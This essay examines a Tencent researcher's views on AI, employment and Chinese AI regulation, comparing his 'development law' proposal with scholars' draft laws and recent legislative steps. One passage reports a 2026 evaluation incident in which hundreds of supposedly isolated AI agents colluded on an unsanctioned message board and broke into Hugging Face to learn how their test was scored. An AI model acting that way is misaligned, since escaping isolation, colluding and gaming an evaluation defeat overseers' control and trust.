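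On work, Si argued in 2024 that large models lower the skill that creative work requires, so more people will become "super-producers" or open one-person companies. He thinks AI spreads intellectual resources more equally, so people with ideas and a talent for using AI could achieve remarkable things at low cost, whatever their background. He also expects "digital employees" to become a reality, but does not discuss human employees.

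Other chapters give some figures. Illustrators in the games industry used to need about a week for a high-quality picture and could now finish one in a day. Tencent's game-making software cut the time needed to model a city from five days to 25 minutes. Fifty artists took three months to make a feature-length remake of *Terminator 2* entirely with AI. The authors chose these examples, which measure output, not employment. A studio that needs a fixed number of pictures will want fewer illustrators, but one that makes more games because costs have fallen might keep them all.

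In the chapter on film, the authors concede that AI will partly replace skills that professionals are proud of, and in the chapter on factories they list having fewer quality inspectors as a benefit. Xu Siyan, who wrote about reasoning, says that AI isn't simply a replacement for human ability. But Xu also points out that software companies have usually charged for each employee who uses a product, and advises start-ups to sell the finished work instead, which would leave customers with less need for those employees.

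Xu describes the super-producer as someone who works well with AI, thinks across disciplines, is innovative and ethically aware, and has a strong personal brand and a wide professional network. People with a brand and a network tend to be doing well already. Xu suggests that super-producers could become the mainstay of the gig economy, where workers often lack the sick pay and pension that come with a job.

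Another weakness in Si's claim about equality is that few can afford to build the external brain, even if everyone may be able to use it. The first chapter of the trends report describes training clusters growing from 10,000 specialised chips towards 100,000, and notes that Meta planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in a year. Most one-person companies would rent AI from a handful of very large companies, including Tencent. Xu compares this future service to electricity. Governments commonly regulate what electricity companies charge and whom they must supply, but Xu doesn't propose anything similar for AI. Open models are Si's best reply, because a small business can run one without a supplier's permission.

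By May 2026 the institute had turned its attention to organisations. Si's keynote at the forum it held with the University of Hong Kong was called "Individual Experience and Organizational Change in the AI Era", according to HKU Faculty of Law, and the research report released there was titled *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*. This shift matters for the argument about equality because someone who works alone with AI keeps whatever they gain, while in a team the employer largely decides how much goes to wages and how many people to keep on.

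Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania gave the other keynote. The English version of the faculty's announcement says it was about employment, while the Chinese version says it was about AI governance. Round tables discussed the economy, society and truth in an age when intelligence is no longer scarce, and the last session was about how close AI is to practising medicine. The audience also heard examples of organisations that had adopted AI from Laiye Technology, Workstream and Tencent's own WorkBuddy. Such cases can show how a company reorganises its work, but they are a poor guide to employment in general because they seldom come from people who lost their jobs in the reorganisation.

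According to the organisers, the participants agreed that society should be open, cautious and collaborative about AI, and should keep improving governance and talent development. Few people would object to those aims, but it is harder to decide who should pay to retrain an illustrator or a quality inspector whose work a model has taken over, and whether companies that sell the models should contribute.

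## How does Si think China should regulate AI?

Si wants China to have an AI law whose main purpose is to help companies develop and use the technology. He would leave safety to existing rules. He proposed this in September 2024, at the end of his survey of large models in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Most of Si's article presents Hunyuan, with many performance figures but no safety evaluation. For example, Si writes that a Tencent medical model produces more than 500 summaries of health check-ups a day, with an adoption rate above 96%. He doesn't say what was wrong with the rest, or whether any of the mistakes could have hurt a patient. He therefore claims that existing safety rules are enough without giving evidence about how safe Tencent's own models are.

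### Five recommendations

Si gives the government five pieces of advice:

1. Back the leading developers so that they can build internationally competitive general models, and meet their needs for data and computing power first. Smaller firms would get a package of cloud computing, datasets, models, software and training.
2. Open up public data in machine-readable form, explore a national collection of training text, and attract AI specialists from abroad, perhaps with a "technology green card".
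3. Concentrate on models for particular industries, where China's large market and many companies create demand.
4. Treat the AI law as a "development law" (发展法).
5. Use new forms of governance to encourage responsible use of large models.

The first three are industrial policy. Under the fourth, lawmakers would concentrate on breakthroughs in core technology and on getting products into use quickly, so that China no longer depends on technology other countries can cut off. On safety, regulators would only apply existing law on content, data security and similar matters. Si opposes any new "industry threshold", a condition companies must meet before entering the market. He also asks lawmakers to consult the industry fully and give it stable expectations.

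Si isn't calling for China to abolish the thresholds it already has. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of generative AI have to file their models with the authorities before deployment. Nearly 800 models had completed the process by May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), an interview with the governance researcher Yao Xu. Si also leaves little room for new duties that apply after launch, such as reporting accidents, because he says that applying existing rules is enough for safety. His objection alone, read narrowly, would allow such duties.

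In his fifth recommendation, Si asks policymakers to focus on the present, uphold "tech for good" and avoid "blindly magnifying" possible future risks. He also wants technical and management measures for value alignment, supported by policy guidelines, standards and technical specifications, but none of these would necessarily stop a company from releasing a model.

Si's word "blindly" leaves open the possibility that some future risks are real. He could reasonably hold that researchers should start work on alignment early while lawmakers wait for better evidence. He doesn't explain how to tell a blind warning from a well-founded one, or who should collect the evidence. His institute's definition of "tech for good" includes preventing misuse, but here the phrase mostly serves as a reason to get on with applications.

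### What changed after 2019

In 2019, Si placed Tencent's ethical principles at the mild end of a range of rules that he expected to include binding regulation, criminal law and treaties. He also argued that fear of human extinction should not stop progress. In 2024 he still held that view, remained optimistic and still relied on developers to remove faults from their own systems. He had called this ethics by design in 2019, and by 2024 the method was value alignment.

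Si's expectations of new law changed. In 2019 he thought that missing certification standards were keeping self-driving cars off the market. By 2024 he worried that more rules would hold technology back. The five recommendations leave out his earlier demand that companies tell customers what a system does and his insistence that humans always stay in charge. He had also asked for precautions against "foreseeable" risks, but in 2024 he doesn't say which future risks are foreseeable.

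China had made many rules in the meantime, including measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and ethics review, so Si could fairly say that much of the regulation he expected had arrived. He was also writing for different readers. The 2019 essay was for an international audience worried about rogue AI, while the 2024 article appeared under a heading about the role of companies in Chinese innovation. He doesn't discuss the change himself, so it is hard to know how much his views changed and how much he was just writing about a different topic.

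### The scholars' drafts

Chinese legal scholars had published detailed proposals before Si's article came out. The one furthest from his advice is a model law from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The law would have a national AI office keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that could do serious harm. A company would need a permit to research, develop or offer anything on the list. To get one, it would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had safety controls, ethics review and emergency procedures.

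The office would check the application within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting it. If technical improvements later changed the risks, the company would have to apply again. Si's warning about new thresholds applies well to this proposal, because a developer that updates a large model every few months could spend much of the year waiting for permits.

The group softened the next version. Zhou Hui, one of its members, explained the changes in a collection of short essays, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024). Listed AI would still need a permit, but services outside the list would have to file only after they reached a certain number of users, and pure research outside it would be exempt from filing. Companies that invested in safety could get tax credits.

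A second group of scholars took a position closer to Si's. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) devotes a chapter to development, covering public computing power, open data and tax credits. It would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use had a different purpose from the original and didn't unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would need a licence only where another law required one.

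But they would also require every developer and provider to assess the risks before offering a product and to report major incidents promptly. "Critical AI" would also require registration, a risk assessment at least once a year, a dedicated safety team and an emergency plan. This category includes general models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Hunyuan would probably qualify, since Si says it has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and receives more than 100 billion calls a day.

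The scholars and Si therefore agree on more than the label "development law" suggests. Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters, quotes Premier Li Qiang's statement that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Si and the scholars mainly disagree about whether the developer of a very powerful model should have extra duties because of the model's power.

### Why Si may be right

A new layer of approval could repeat work that companies already do. Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT who helped write the second draft, reported that companies struggled to separate the assessment of large models from ethics review, because the two partly overlap. Duplication was still a concern in October 2026, when Zhejiang University published its own draft law. That draft tries to deal with duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Yi and Shan (2026) in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, a report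 for the magazine Caixin.

Another reason for caution is that AI changes too quickly for an all-encompassing law to keep up, Yao said in the interview with the magazine Southern People Weekly, republished by Fudan University. He said China should adjust its existing rules in small steps. He considers the European Union's AI Act a cautionary example because it is already proving difficult to adapt. An unsuitable rule is easier to fix in a ministry's interim measures than in a national law.

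Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中国人工智能立法*, gives a more theoretical version of Si's worry about magnified risks. Sun, a law professor at Zhejiang University, says that people treat bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence as if they will all arrive at once, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. His point about probability is correct, but a regulator also has to consider the chance that at least one serious risk occurs, which can only rise as more risks are added to the list. Sun still wants stricter requirements as systems become more autonomous and their decisions more important, and thinks the EU's approach may regulate highly autonomous AI too little.

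Tencent has an interest in these proposals. As a leading developer, it would be among the first to get data and computing power, and it would avoid the cost of new requirements. That is a reason to check Si's claims, but scholars who don't sell models make some of the same arguments. Strict rules might also help Tencent in one respect. Cheng Ying warns that treating all companies alike can give large firms an advantage, because small ones have less money and expertise for compliance.

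### Why existing rules may not be enough

The first difficulty is that the main measures on algorithms and generative AI deal with services. Han Xuzhi, another of the scholars who drafted the 2024 proposal, says this is because of the limits on the internet regulator's powers. He wants the law to cover AI products too, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, along with their development. Rules that stop a chatbot from producing forbidden text aren't much help when a robot injures someone.

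The rules also have a low legal rank. A lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) explains that courts can use the generative AI measures when considering a company's duty of care, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns or has infringed a copyright. This is a problem for Si's programme, because he wants more training data and stable expectations, and a national law could provide both more securely than interim measures can.

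Although Yao opposes a single sweeping law, he thinks clear limits and entry requirements can also promote innovation by reducing uncertainty. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, goes further and proposes a dedicated law built around trust. Wang argues that users will be more willing to adopt AI if they trust that they can get redress, and that companies will invest more if they trust the rules. Wang would require high-risk algorithms to go through filing and a substantive review, but would impose much lighter requirements on shopping recommendations. The economic benefit is plausible, though Wang supports it mostly with theory rather than figures.

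Waiting to regulate also has risks. Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily mentioned the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is fairly easy to control early on, when its dangers are hard to see, but expensive to control once the dangers are clear, because by then it has spread. Si's warning against magnifying future risks addresses the difficulty of foreseeing dangers but not the difficulty of controlling a technology after it has spread.

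An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a useful test of Si's advice, although no Tencent system was involved. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the following month and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

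Hundreds of agents conspired to get out of a test less than two years after September 2024, when a warning about this might well have sounded like a blindly magnified risk. Content rules barely apply to such a case, and data security law would mostly apply after the break-in. Filing a model before deployment is also too late if the trouble starts during testing. Si's support for alignment research looks more useful, since agents that shared their developer's intentions wouldn't have done this. Standards for isolating agents during tests would also fit his fifth recommendation, but he doesn't say they should be compulsory.

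The scholars' drafts wouldn't necessarily have prevented it either. Incident reports and emergency plans mostly help after something has gone wrong. The model law's permit requirement would cover research, but a company like OpenAI might well have had the staff and procedures to get a permit. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, so it doesn't refute what Si wrote about extinction in 2019. But it does count against regulating powerful agents only through existing content and data rules until a new danger is obvious.

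Some requirements wouldn't keep anyone out of the market. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports that after the break-in, two members of the US Congress proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, restrict and shut them down. A Chinese version would turn Tencent's old principle that AI should be "controllable" into a legal duty. Si could support it without giving up his objection to entry thresholds, though he would have to accept that existing safety rules aren't enough.

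### Where the legislation stands

In early November 2026 China still had no national AI law, though the government had planned in 2023 to prepare a draft for the legislature. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported that Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, renewed the call in December 2025 for a law to promote AI's "healthy development".

The same phrase appears in both official work plans published on May 11, 2026, which Chen Lei (2026) discussed with two scholars in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*, an article for the newspaper Legal Daily. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress was less definite, saying that the responsible bodies should research and draft legislation and that it would consider the results as circumstances allowed. One of the scholars,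 Zhi Zhenfeng, wants the law to emphasize innovation, as Si does. But he would also eventually give the rules on filing, transparency and safety assessment a higher legal rank, and define the liability of developers, providers and users.

Courts and local governments have moved faster. On September 7 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for AI cases. In *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, published in the Beijing News, Cheng Zijiao (2026) explained that under the guidance a company's liability should match its ability to control the harm. A provider doesn't have to check every answer its model gives, but it must act when someone notifies it that an answer infringes their rights.

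Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, mainly to build up the industry. *AI立法地方探路* (Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling, 2026), an article in the state magazine Liaowang, describes a new group of drafts that still have "promotion" in their titles but contain more specific safety duties. Jiangsu province's draft would make providers explain algorithmic decisions that may affect people's interests in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice, much as Si proposed in 2019. The reporters also write that recent disclosures of agents misbehaving in training make human control of AI more urgent.

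National policy also seems to be putting development in the title while including more safety measures than Si recommended. On November 3 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. These could apply during testing, which a filing before deployment comes too late to cover. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session without passing an AI law. It had ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to the Antarctic, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
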